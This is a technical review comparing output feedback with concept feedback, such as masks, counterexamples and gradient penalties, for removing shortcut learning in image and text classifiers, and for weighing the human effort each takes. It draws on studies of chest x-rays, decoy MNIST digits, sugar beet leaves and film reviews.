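# Correcting a model's concepts instead of its outputs

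## Two kinds of correction and how to compare their cost

People train AI models partly by correcting them. Usually they give *output feedback*, which corrects the final answer. For example, a person supplies the right label for an image, scores a reply, or picks the better of two. A person can also give *concept feedback*, which corrects something between the input and the answer, such as an explanation the model gives, an intermediate concept it computes, or a reasoning step it writes down. Researchers have worked on concept feedback since at least 1990, largely in the hope that it takes less human effort than labelling. Whether it does depends a good deal on how one counts the effort.

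### One error, corrected twice

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, took 158,323 chest x-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. The disease appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test images from these two systems. The network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on the pool, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. It reached 0.815 at Indiana University, which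 supplied none of its training images.

The hospital is a *shortcut* here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases that matter. It is also easy to detect, because radiology technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image, often in a way particular to their site. Zech and colleagues trained a second network only to identify the hospital. It was right on 99.95% of the NIH images, and heat maps showed that it had picked up the token.

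If the pneumonia network flags a healthy patient at Mount Sinai, a radiologist giving output feedback changes the answer to "no pneumonia", and does the same for other patients until the hospital no longer predicts the disease. Zech and colleagues simulated the result by choosing which 20,000 patients to train on, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. When 5% of the patients from each system had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on those two systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two systems but 0.641 in Indiana. So labels can remove the shortcut if there are enough of them from patients who break the pattern.

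With concept feedback, the radiologist circles the token on one image and instructs the training procedure to ignore it. That is a single mark, against what may be thousands of labels. In this case it would probably fail. The hospital-naming network divided each image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them each sufficed to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. A network barred from using the token could read the hospital off most of the rest of the picture. (The heat maps belong to the hospital-naming network; that the pneumonia network uses the token is an inference.)

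### What a person can correct

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the two kinds of correction with an email filter. A user can correct the output by labelling a colleague's message about baseball as personal. In a system named EluciDebug, the user can instead see which words drive the sorting and raise or lower their weights. Feedback about which features matter is one form of concept feedback. For images, concept feedback is usually a *mask*, in which a person marks the parts that the model should ignore or use. Some models first compute named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derive the answer from those concepts alone, so a person can overwrite a wrong concept. In written reasoning, a reader can grade each step instead of the conclusion.

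The remaining form reaches inside the network. A concept, as Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, use the word, is a unit of explanation that humans understand, and many methods represent it as a direction in the network's internal activity. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, find the direction for "chest drain" by averaging the activity over x-rays that show a drain and subtracting the average over x-rays that do not:

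v = δ / ‖δ‖, where δ = E(z | drain) − E(z | no drain)

Here z is the list of numbers the network computes at a chosen layer. Training then adds a penalty that grows with how much the answer depends on v. The person's job is to sort examples into two groups.

Names for the two kinds of correction vary. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports an experiment with a text classifier, comparing no feedback with "decision-based" and "explanation-based" feedback. Decision-based feedback corresponds to output feedback, and explanation-based feedback corresponds to concept feedback on explanations.

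### Attribution maps and faithfulness

For images, the explanation a person corrects is usually an *attribution map*, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the prediction. The simplest version uses *input gradients*. It scores each pixel x_d by |∂s/∂x_d|, which measures how much the class score s would change if the pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the scores for all pixels.

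Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid, averages it into one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. The result is a blurry heat map that can be laid over the photograph. LIME needs no access to the network's interior, so it is widely applicable. It generates many random variants of the input, collects the model's outputs, fits a simple model to them and uses that model to estimate the relevance of each part of the input. This is slower, and the random sampling can make the explanation imprecise.

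A *faithful* explanation reports what the model's answer depends on. An explanation can look sensible without being faithful, so checking it requires an independent test of what the model depends on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such a test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand x-rays of all children before puberty, trained a network to classify bone age, and then added the tag to images that the network had placed in other age groups. If more than 85% of those predictions changed to "pre-puberty", they concluded that the network relied on the tag. If the rate stayed below 10% for every age group and every planted signal, including the tag, they treated the network as clean.

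By this standard, attribution maps revealed a visible tag to someone who already suspected it and looked at images that carried it. They did worse with a blurred background, and they could not conclusively expose a signal that nobody suspected. They also highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it. In an accompanying study with 200 people, none of the explanations tested was effective for participants who had no warning about the signal.

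Even a faithful map leaves some ambiguity. Teso and colleagues point out that when it highlights a red sports car, the answer may depend on the car, on its being a sports car, or on the colour red.

### Why labels can leave the wrong rule standing

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) argue for concept feedback in terms of "credit assignment". Many features of an example could explain its label, and the label alone doesn't show which one does. More examples normally rule out some of these features, but they can't separate two that always occur together. Fel and colleagues assembled 1,152 chest x-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and no other patient had one. "Collapsed lung" and "drain" fit the labels equally well, however many x-rays of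 this kind are added. A classifier trained on these x-rays got 33.3% right in the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data.

Penalising the drain direction closed most of that gap. But to compute the direction, Fel and colleagues used 600 x-rays labelled for both disease and drain, 150 for each combination. These include 150 collapsed lungs without a drain, and the disease labels on those images alone would have been enough to distinguish the two rules. Disease labels can't do this only when such images are missing or nobody knows to look for them. The experiment therefore shows that correcting a concept works, but not that it reduces the annotation needed.

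Their experiment with birds provides stronger evidence. Every landbird in the training set appeared against land and every waterbird against water, and after ordinary training, accuracy in the worst group was 51.6%. The correction used 128 images, made by pasting each of 64 birds onto both backgrounds, with no information about which kind of bird they showed. It raised accuracy in the worst group to between 93% and 97.7%. Such pairs are easy to make in a composite data set but hard to obtain in a hospital.

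The other argument is that one explanation can correct many examples. *ExSum* (2022) describes a COVID-19 data set in which most positive x-rays carry the watermark of one hospital. A single objection to the watermark applies to every image that has it, whereas a label applies to only one image. Teso and colleagues therefore hold that a few explanations are often worth many labels. It is less clear how far this is true of masks, because a mask marks pixels in one image and the correction reaches other images only if the model generalizes from it during training.

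### When a concept correction can fail

If a heat map wrongly shows the model relying on the hospital tag, correcting it wastes the person's time and gives the model no useful information. The explanation therefore has to be faithful to the model, and the person has to know enough to recognise which features matter. *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) gives the example of "ct", a highly informative word in news articles about company earnings. An annotator who does not know that it stands for cents will pass over it. Similarly, one of Zech and colleagues' networks distinguished x-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those from its wards with perfect accuracy, but the researchers noticed that the emergency department's x-rays had inverted colours only when they went through the images by hand.

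A model can also satisfy a correction superficially. Fel and colleagues observed that a penalized concept can move to another part of the network's internal activity, where the penalty no longer applies. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues found no strong correspondence on medical images between how closely attribution maps matched experts' masks and how well the models performed on shifted data.

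Satriani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women in photographs and corrected it with outlines of the person. In the setting with the best focus, the overlap between heat map and outline rose from 0.316 to 0.502 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%. Accuracy fell in 20 of the 22 settings they tried. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. Any shortcut in the background still helped on the test, so a model that stopped using it would lose accuracy.

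### Counting the gain and the effort

A correction has to improve results on cases where the shortcut fails. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, describe an earlier network for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.940 on x-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. A single overall figure would hide this difference. When researchers know which group each case belongs to, they can report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and shortcut. Otherwise they can test at a new hospital, where the networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance. Group labels can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five x-rays with the label "no drain" and found a drain in three.

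Human effort can be measured in three ways: *corrections*, the occasions on which a person responds to the model; *separate annotations*, the individual labels, marks and concept values the person supplies on those occasions; and *minutes of human time*. The choice of measure can reverse the result of a comparison. Annotators for Zaidan and colleagues labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the phrases that justified the label. With the same number of reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Counted in reviews, this improvement took no extra effort. Counted in annotations, it took much more, since the main annotator highlighted between eight and nine phrases per review on top of the one label. The work took most annotators roughly twice as many minutes, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on twice as many plain labels.

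Simulated feedback needs separate treatment when comparing human effort. Satriani and colleagues took their outlines from an existing data set, so they recorded no human time, although someone had to draw those outlines. Their software also made up to five altered copies of each photograph from a single outline, which enlarged the training set without adding human work.

### From word lists to explanatory interactive learning

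*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) traces feature feedback to Croft and Das in 1990. Raghavan and colleagues tested it in 2006 within *active learning*, where the algorithm selects documents for a person to label. They also asked the person which words matter. To measure the potential gain, they first used a simulated "oracle" with near-perfect knowledge of the useful words. People then identified more than half of the most relevant words, and labeling a word took them about a fifth as long as labeling a document.

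A year later Zaidan and colleagues turned highlighted phrases into a constraint on the classifier. They deleted a highlighted phrase from a review x to obtain a poorer version v, and required the classifier to be less sure of v than of x:

y (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

Here y is the label (+1 or −1), w the classifier's weights and μ the required margin; the full method allows violations but penalizes them. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) presented DUALIST, which learns from labels on both words and documents fast enough for live use.

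In these systems, people judged words or phrases without first seeing an explanation of a particular prediction. EluciDebug provided such explanations for email, using a simple classifier whose weights a user could read and change. In 2019 Teso and Kersting extended this approach to opaque models and called it *explanatory interactive learning* (XIL). In XIL, the model shows an example with its prediction and an explanation, a person corrects either or both, and the model retrains. Their algorithm, CAIPI, used LIME to generate explanations and turned each correction into extra training examples. In 2020 Schramowski and colleagues replaced LIME with Grad-CAM, and replaced the extra examples with a direct penalty on the regions the person had marked. These changes shortened training and made the method suitable for deep image networks.

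## Marking irrelevant pixels in images with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test a correction most cleanly on a shortcut they planted themselves, because they know where it is and can break its link to the label in the test images. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels to a random corner of each 28 × 28 image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images the shade of the square is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 has a white square (255) and a 9 has a nearly black one (30). In the test images the shade is random. A network with two small hidden layers, which gets 96% of ordinary test digits right, reached 99.6% on the training images with squares but only 55% on the test images with squares. Later researchers added the same squares to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 pictures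 of ten kinds of clothing.

The program that draws the square also supplies the mask, so the decoy experiments contain no measurement of human effort.

### A penalty on gradients inside the mask

Ross and colleagues added the correction to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes images, d pixels and k classes. The first term is the usual prediction loss. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to class k, so the term shrinks as the network gives the right class a higher probability.

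The second term contains the human feedback. The mask A has Aₙ_d = 1 where a person has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so only marked pixels contribute to the term. The derivative is the input gradient of the log probabilities summed over the classes. Training can reduce the term only by making the output less sensitive to the marked pixels. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small, which is a standard way to limit overfitting.

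Ross and colleagues decided against pushing gradients up on the relevant pixels instead, because a confident network often has small gradients everywhere and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Their version also tolerates missing or inaccurate masks. An image without a mask adds nothing to the second term, and because the penalty is soft, a careless mask discourages the use of a good pixel without removing it.

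Researchers normally choose a weight like λ₁ by accuracy on held-out images, but held-out images from the same source contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

With a mask on every square, the network did as well on the decoy test images as the same network does on ordinary digits. The penalty also worked on a table in which Ross and colleagues had joined four measurements of iris flowers to thirty measurements of breast tumours. The uncorrected network scored 92%, but only 81% when they removed the flower columns from the test data. After they penalized those columns, it scored almost the same with and without them. The same columns are irrelevant in every row of such a table, so a person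 can fill in the whole mask with one decision, but the irrelevant part of a photograph usually changes position from one image to the next.

Ross and colleagues also tried a procedure that needs no human masks. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another network under that mask, and repeats. An expert then picks the network that relies on sensible features. On the decoy digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy. This probably worked because the planted square provides the easiest rule in the data, so a network learns it first. A subtler shortcut might turn up late in the sequence or not at all.

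### Turning a correction into training examples

A gradient penalty only works on models that have gradients. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, designed CAIPI for any model that learns from labelled examples. It runs in a loop:

1. The program trains a classifier on a small labelled set.
2. It selects an unlabelled example, usually one about which the classifier is unsure.
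3. The classifier predicts a label, and LIME estimates which parts of the example mattered most.
4. A person sees the example, the prediction and the explanation, and responds.
5. The program adds the response to the training set, retrains the classifier and returns to step 2, until it has used up its budget of rounds or the classifier is good enough.

In step 4, the person's response depends on whether the prediction and the explanation are right. If both are right, no correction is needed. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies only the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant parts. CAIPI thus collects output feedback on the classifier's mistakes and concept feedback on its correct predictions, where a label would not reveal the fault.

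Suppose the classifier recognizes a shirt, but the explanation highlights the grey square. The program makes c copies of the picture, changes the square in each, and labels all of them "shirt". The new pixels can be random, set to another chosen value, or copied from another training image of the same class. If the person has marked several parts, the program makes c copies for each one.

Teso and Kersting explain with a linear classifier why these counterexamples work. The classifier scores an example by w · φ(x) + b, where φ(x) lists its features and w their weights. Suppose there are two features and only the first is relevant, so the second should have a weight of zero. Each counterexample has to fall on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed margin. If two counterexamples x̄₁ and x̄₂ made from the same original both lie exactly on the margin, their scores are equal, and subtracting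 one from the other gives

w · (φ(x̄₁) − φ(x̄₂)) = 0

The copies differ only in the irrelevant feature, so its weight has to be zero. In practice, with few copies and a more complicated model, the counterexamples push the model toward ignoring the feature but don't guarantee that it will.

This procedure turns concept feedback back into labelled examples. The training set lacked images such as a shirt with the shade of grey associated with trousers. Someone who found such images could label them and get much the same data. The mask makes that search unnecessary, and the new images need no labelling because each copy inherits the label of the original.

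On the decoy fashion images, Teso and Kersting left out the interactive loop and added counterexamples for every training image. Without corrections, the network classified 48% of the test images correctly. One counterexample per image raised this to 82%, and three or five raised it to about 85%, roughly what the gradient penalty achieved with the same network. The experiment shows that counterexamples remove most of the damage done by the decoys, but it doesn't show how few would be enough, because every image came with a perfect simulated correction.

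### Labels that fit two rules

Ross and colleagues also built a task in which more labels of the same kind could not have helped, because two different rules fit every label. The images are 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In the first class, the four corners all have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the second class, neither rule holds.

Their network learned the corner rule every time they trained it. When they marked the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, it switched to the top-row rule. Fifty marked images were enough if the software included them in every minibatch, the small group of examples a network processes in one training step. This reduced the number of marked images by a factor of twenty without changing how a person marks each one, so the number needed depends partly on the training software.

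Masks reduced the need for labels as well. When Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Each of those images needs both a label and a mask, so by these figures masks save work unless drawing one takes as long as labelling about 100 images. But a mask that leaves only four of 25 pixels tells the network most of what it has to learn. When only the corners were marked, the network had to use the top-row rule, and its accuracy was lower than without masks until the training set was fairly large. Ross and colleagues suggest that this rule is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

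Teso and Kersting gave the same task to support vector machines, which separate two classes with a linear boundary. The input recorded whether the colours in each pair of pixels matched, so either rule needed only a handful of pairs. The standard version penalizes the squares of the weights (an L2 penalty), which tends to spread weight over many pairs. It could have represented either rule alone, but it kept using both, and the counterexamples had little effect. Another version penalizes the absolute size of the weights (L1), which sets most of them to zero. Without corrections, this version relied more on the top-row rule. It moved clearly towards the corner rule when the simulated user's corrections favoured the corners, and it learned the top-row rule faster when they favoured the top row.

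With the same ambiguous labels, Ross and colleagues' network relied on the corners and the L1 machine on the top row. Corrections could override this bias, but only if training favoured a sparse rule or, as in the neural network, directly penalised reliance on the marked pixels.

### Six methods on the same squares

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six ways of using a mask. They trained a small convolutional network on 60,000 decoy digits or decoy fashion images, each image paired with a mask, and tested it on 10,000 images with random squares. Four of the methods penalize explanations that fall inside the marked square and differ in how they compute the explanation. HINT instead uses a mask that marks the digit or garment, and rewards the network when its Grad-CAM map highlights the marked area.

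| Method | How it uses the mask | Decoy digits | Decoy fashion | Training time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 78.9% | 58.3% | 96 s |
| Gradient penalty | Penalizes input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 492 s |
| Grad-CAM penalty | Penalizes the heat map | 97.4% | 78.6% | 291 s |
| Influence penalty | Penalizes gradients weighted by second derivatives | 99.1% | 87.6% | 1,009 s |
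| CDEP | Penalizes the square's estimated contribution to the output | 97.1% | 76.7% | 451 s |
| HINT | Rewards attention to the object | 96.6% | 58.2% | 286 s |
| Counterexamples | Adds copies with a random square | 98.9% | 87.7% | 178 s |
| No squares in the data | – | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

On digits, every method recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. On clothing, only the gradient penalty recovered all of it, and HINT did not improve accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right region was not enough to stop the network from relying on the square; a network can attend to the garment and the square at once. On a third data set, of real skin lesions, no method improved test accuracy, but wrong-reason scores still fell for most combinations of method and attribution map. These scores measure the share of the marked region that the map highlights.

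These accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Friedrich and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the best accuracy on the test images, where the shortcut fails. Someone correcting a model that uses a real shortcut would first have to collect and label such images. Those labels are output feedback, which a count of masks leaves out. Counterexamples have no penalty weight to tune, and of the methods that do, the gradient penalty was the least sensitive to the weight chosen.

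Friedrich and colleagues then gave the network masks for only a random subset of the training images. With the gradient penalty, a few dozen masks were enough to stop the network from relying on the square, while counterexamples required considerably more. One likely reason is that all the original images, in which the square still predicts the label, stay in the training set and far outnumber a small set of counterexamples.

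A few dozen masks take very little work to make, but they were added to 60,000 labels and did not replace any. The benchmark also had no run in which a person labelled extra images containing random squares. The counterexamples come closest to such a run, since each is a labelled image that breaks the pattern, although it repeats a garment or digit already in the data. If they are treated as that comparison, the gap between the two methods is some evidence that a mask helps more as a penalty than as a new labelled example.

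Most of these experiments applied the correction from the start of training, but in practice people usually discover a shortcut in a finished model. Friedrich and colleagues therefore also trained the network for 50 passes through the confounded data before switching the correction on. Four of the six methods repaired the network, but CDEP and the influence penalty did not. With the gradient penalty, accuracy dropped steeply before it recovered, which they attributed to insufficient tuning.

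### Diseased leaves and a telltale gel

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) worked with a shortcut that nobody had planted. Their data set contains 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, 504 of them healthy and 1,906 from plants that the researchers had infected with the fungus *Cercospora beticola*. Only about half of the infected samples showed visible spots. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient gel, under a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light, including some beyond the visible range.

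A convolutional network told the two groups apart with a balanced accuracy of 99%, which the plant scientists found suspiciously good. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. Grad-CAM maps showed that for infected samples the network relied on the gel and largely ignored the spots on the leaf. Measurements confirmed that the gel under infected leaves reflected light differently.

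A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and maps and decided that the background is always a wrong reason. This required less knowledge than marking the right reason would have, because even an expert can't point to the pixels that should decide the prediction for an infected leaf without symptoms. For each sample, Schramowski and colleagues made a mask of everything outside the leaf and penalized Grad-CAM activity there. The expert supplied only one rule for the whole data set, but a person or program still had to outline each leaf. Choosing the penalty weight also took human work, because the researchers did it by inspecting the resulting maps.

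Correction lowered accuracy on the original images from 99% to 95%. Some loss was expected, because those images still contained the telltale gel. Schramowski and colleagues had no test images without the gel, so they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform average colour. The uncorrected network scored 81% and the corrected one 87% when the average came from the background of the training images. The scores were 50% and 82% when it came from the full images, leaves included.

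The correction clearly reduced the network's dependence on the gel but did not eliminate it, since a network that ignored the background should have stayed close to 95% in both tests. The fall to 50% is hard to interpret, because an artificial background can also disrupt a network's predictions just by being unfamiliar. The tests replaced only the background, so they don't show how well the corrected network would do on leaves from another laboratory.

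Schramowski and colleagues trained a second network on only ordinary colour images of the same leaves. Its accuracy changed little, from 89% to 87%, but no penalty weight between 0.1 and 1,000 stopped it from using the background. They point out that the hyperspectral network used signals from the leaf outside the visible range, which the colour images lack. A penalty can discourage a network from using one rule, but the network can switch only if the data contain another rule that works.

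They also tried the gradient penalty on photographs of animals and buses, where some of the horse photographs had a source tag in the lower left corner. The corrected network's maps no longer highlighted the tag, and its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The drop is hard to interpret because the test photographs came from the same collection and included the tags.

### Men and women in photographs

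Satriani and colleagues applied these methods to a larger network pretrained on a big, general collection of photographs. They selected 1,830 pictures of one person each, half of them men and half women. In each round the software picked five photographs for correction, and the researchers corrected the network with the gradient penalty, counterexamples or both. Accuracy fell in 20 of 22 settings.

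The corrections shifted the network's attention away from the background, whose share of the total heat-map weight fell from 74% to 49% in the best setting. But the one clear rise in accuracy, from 74.58% to 75.42%, amounts to about two photographs in a test set of 257.

Satriani and colleagues also report fairer errors. Women made up 53.8% of the misclassified people before correction and 52.0% in the setting where accuracy fell to 66.1%. But in that setting the network misclassified more women and more men. Misclassified women rose from about 14% to about 18% of all test photographs, and the split became slightly more even because errors on men grew by a somewhat larger factor.

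Part of the difficulty is that a person's outline includes their clothes, so a network that associates a garment with women can satisfy the mask perfectly. Masks correct which pixels a network uses, and the clothes are in the same region as the legitimate evidence.

Their comparison of selection rules is more useful for saving effort. Active learning normally selects examples the model is unsure about. With the penalty, alone or combined with counterexamples, Satriani and colleagues got better focus and higher accuracy by choosing photographs that the network classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. With counterexamples alone, choosing these photographs mostly improved focus more but also reduced accuracy more. This fits CAIPI's case of a right answer with a wrong reason. A strong shortcut makes a network confident, so selecting uncertain examples may miss the images that most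 need a mask.

### Larger networks and easier questions

Most of the strong early results come from networks with a few layers and images of 28 × 28 pixels or less. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that the original gradient penalty becomes unreliable in more complex networks. It flattens the output only at the training images themselves. A network can be flat at one point and steep a short distance away, so a slightly different grey square may still change its answer. They therefore penalize the largest gradient within a small neighbourhood of each image:

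max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

Here m is the mask, f is the network's output, ξ is a change to the input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so only marked pixels vary. Computing this maximum exactly is infeasible for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by sampling random changes, using gradients to search for a bad change, or calculating an upper bound.

Their method beat earlier ones by an average of six percentage points. The largest networks they applied it to were ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and the language model BERT, both small by current standards. Masks on 20% of the training examples were enough, and the quality of the masks mattered more than their number. For a data set the size of MNIST, 20% would mean 12,000 masks, so the few dozen that were enough for the decoy digits may not be typical.

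*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models trained on vast image collections still pick up shortcuts, such as the differences between laboratories' scanners in tissue images. It also notes that a person cannot mark some shortcuts on an attribution map, including an object's size, an image's overall colour and the absence of something.

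Their alternative needs no masks. A generative model alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the relevant feature has really changed. In one task, the classifier must recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people in the training data are men. When the generator alters an image of a blond woman until the classifier labels it "not blond", it sometimes turns her into a blond man. The teacher rejects the change, and the image goes into the training set with the label "blond". A human teacher doesn't have to suspect the shortcut beforehand and answers only yes or no. As in CAIPI, this produces a labelled example that breaks the pattern, but here the person's answer is effectively the label. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) also starts from altered images. It uses pairs that differ only in the misleading attribute, so someone must know that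 attribute beforehand, and it penalizes differences within each pair in how the network's features contribute to its answer.

Bender and colleagues also use the teacher's answers to decide when to stop. They measure how many of the generated changes to held-out images the teacher accepts, instead of relying on validation accuracy, which the shortcut inflates. They consider human teachers impractical for experiments that require thousands of judgements. One substitute they propose is a second classifier trained on data without the shortcut. Anyone who has such data could train the first classifier on it directly, so this substitute is useful for testing the method but not for measuring how much human time it saves.

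## When the explanation improves and the model does not

Test images with random squares make it easy to tell whether a correction has worked. Most real shortcuts have no such test set, so researchers often check the explanation instead. If the attribution map no longer highlights the hospital tag, they conclude that the network has stopped using it. This inference is weak when training penalized that highlighting, because training may have changed the map without stopping the network from using the tag.

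### The wrong-reason score

Friedrich and colleagues introduced the wrong-reason score in their 2022 benchmark to replace judging maps by eye. For an image X and a mask M that marks the shortcut, it is

WR(X, M) = Σ [ b_τ(norm⁺(expl(X))) ⊙ M ] / Σ M

Here expl(X) is the attribution map. The function norm⁺ sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. Then b_τ sets values above a threshold τ to 1 and all others to 0. Multiplying by M keeps only the marked pixels, and ΣM is the number of marked pixels. A decoy square has 16 pixels, so if four of them exceed the threshold, the score is 25%. The threshold can be the average pixel value over all maps in the test set, and the published scores are averages over the test images that contain the shortcut.

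Because of the rescaling, the score doesn't measure how strongly the network responds in absolute terms. A network that barely reacts to the square can still score well above zero if it barely reacts to anything else. A score of zero doesn't mean the network uses the right evidence, since it may have switched to a different shortcut outside the mask.

### One network, four explanation methods

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) trained networks on the decoy digits to satisfy one explanation method and then inspected them with others. They used input gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

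| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 41.3% | 59.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 32.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 21.0% | 33.3% |
| Influence penalty | 99.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% | 17.8% | 37.7% |
| All three penalties | 98.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 27.9% |
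| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The last four columns are wrong-reason scores. The gradient penalty reduced the gradient score to zero, but the LIME score fell only to 32.1%. Using all three penalties together lowered most of the scores further, but the LIME score was still near 28%.

The network may still rely on the square in some way that gradients miss, or it may have stopped relying on it and the LIME score may be wrong. Test accuracy favours the second possibility. With the gradient penalty, the network got 98.8% of the digits right even though the squares had random shades. A network trained on digits without squares had the same accuracy. If the penalised network had relied much on the square, it would have made more mistakes.

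The counterexamples provide further evidence, because their LIME score is still 36.9% even though they penalize no attribution map and instead break the link between shade and digit in the training data. It would be odd if such different corrections all left the same kind of hidden reliance. The published tables don't include the most helpful comparison, which is the LIME score of a network that had never seen an informative square. If that score were also around 30%, the remainder would be an artefact.

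Two faithful methods can also produce incompatible maps, because each makes its own assumptions about what counts as influence. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, point out that "the explanation" of a prediction is not well defined. LIME measures how the output responds when parts of the image change substantially, while an input gradient measures its response to an infinitesimal change. A network could respond to the large changes but not to the infinitesimal ones.

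Accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because it misses changes too small to flip an answer. The scores and the accuracy disagree more clearly on the decoy clothing, which is harder to recognize. The Grad-CAM penalty lowered the Grad-CAM score from 34.8% to 4.6% and the gradient score from 25.0% to 2.1%, so both methods indicated that the network barely relied on the squares. Yet its test accuracy was 78.6%, about ten points below that of a network trained without squares. Some of that shortfall may be general damage from the penalty, since accuracy on the training images also dropped, to 90.2%. By contrast, CDEP, which penalizes the square's estimated contribution to the output, raised accuracy from 58.3% to 76.7% while the Grad-CAM score got slightly worse.

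### The same problem in text

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found a clearer case in language. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, and penalised it when its explanation differed from the words people considered relevant. The explanation was the attention in the network's top layer, meaning the weights that layer uses to combine information from different words. They measured agreement by AUC, here the chance that an explanation method ranks a relevant word above an irrelevant one.

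For top-layer attention, agreement rose from 35.6% to 78.6%. Ferreira and colleagues also applied five methods not used in training. Agreement changed by less than half a percentage point for four of them and rose from 59.0% to 64.5% for the fifth. The classifier was producing the explanation people wanted without relying much more on the words they had chosen.

The model did get slightly better on reviews from other sources. On one collection of long film reviews, its F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, rose from 91.0 to 93.1. Earlier work had attributed such gains to greater reliance on the right words. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues forced the agreement to be high for a method that follows attention through all the layers. Agreement then changed for every method, rising from 57.5% to 81.3% for one of the held-out methods. But F1 on the long reviews fell to 89.6,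 below the score without any word annotations. The annotations had therefore helped for some other reason. The spread of results over 15 runs suggests that they may have made training less likely to end in an unusually bad model.

The experiment with top-layer attention shows more generally that training can give a model harmless-looking explanations while it goes on behaving much as before.

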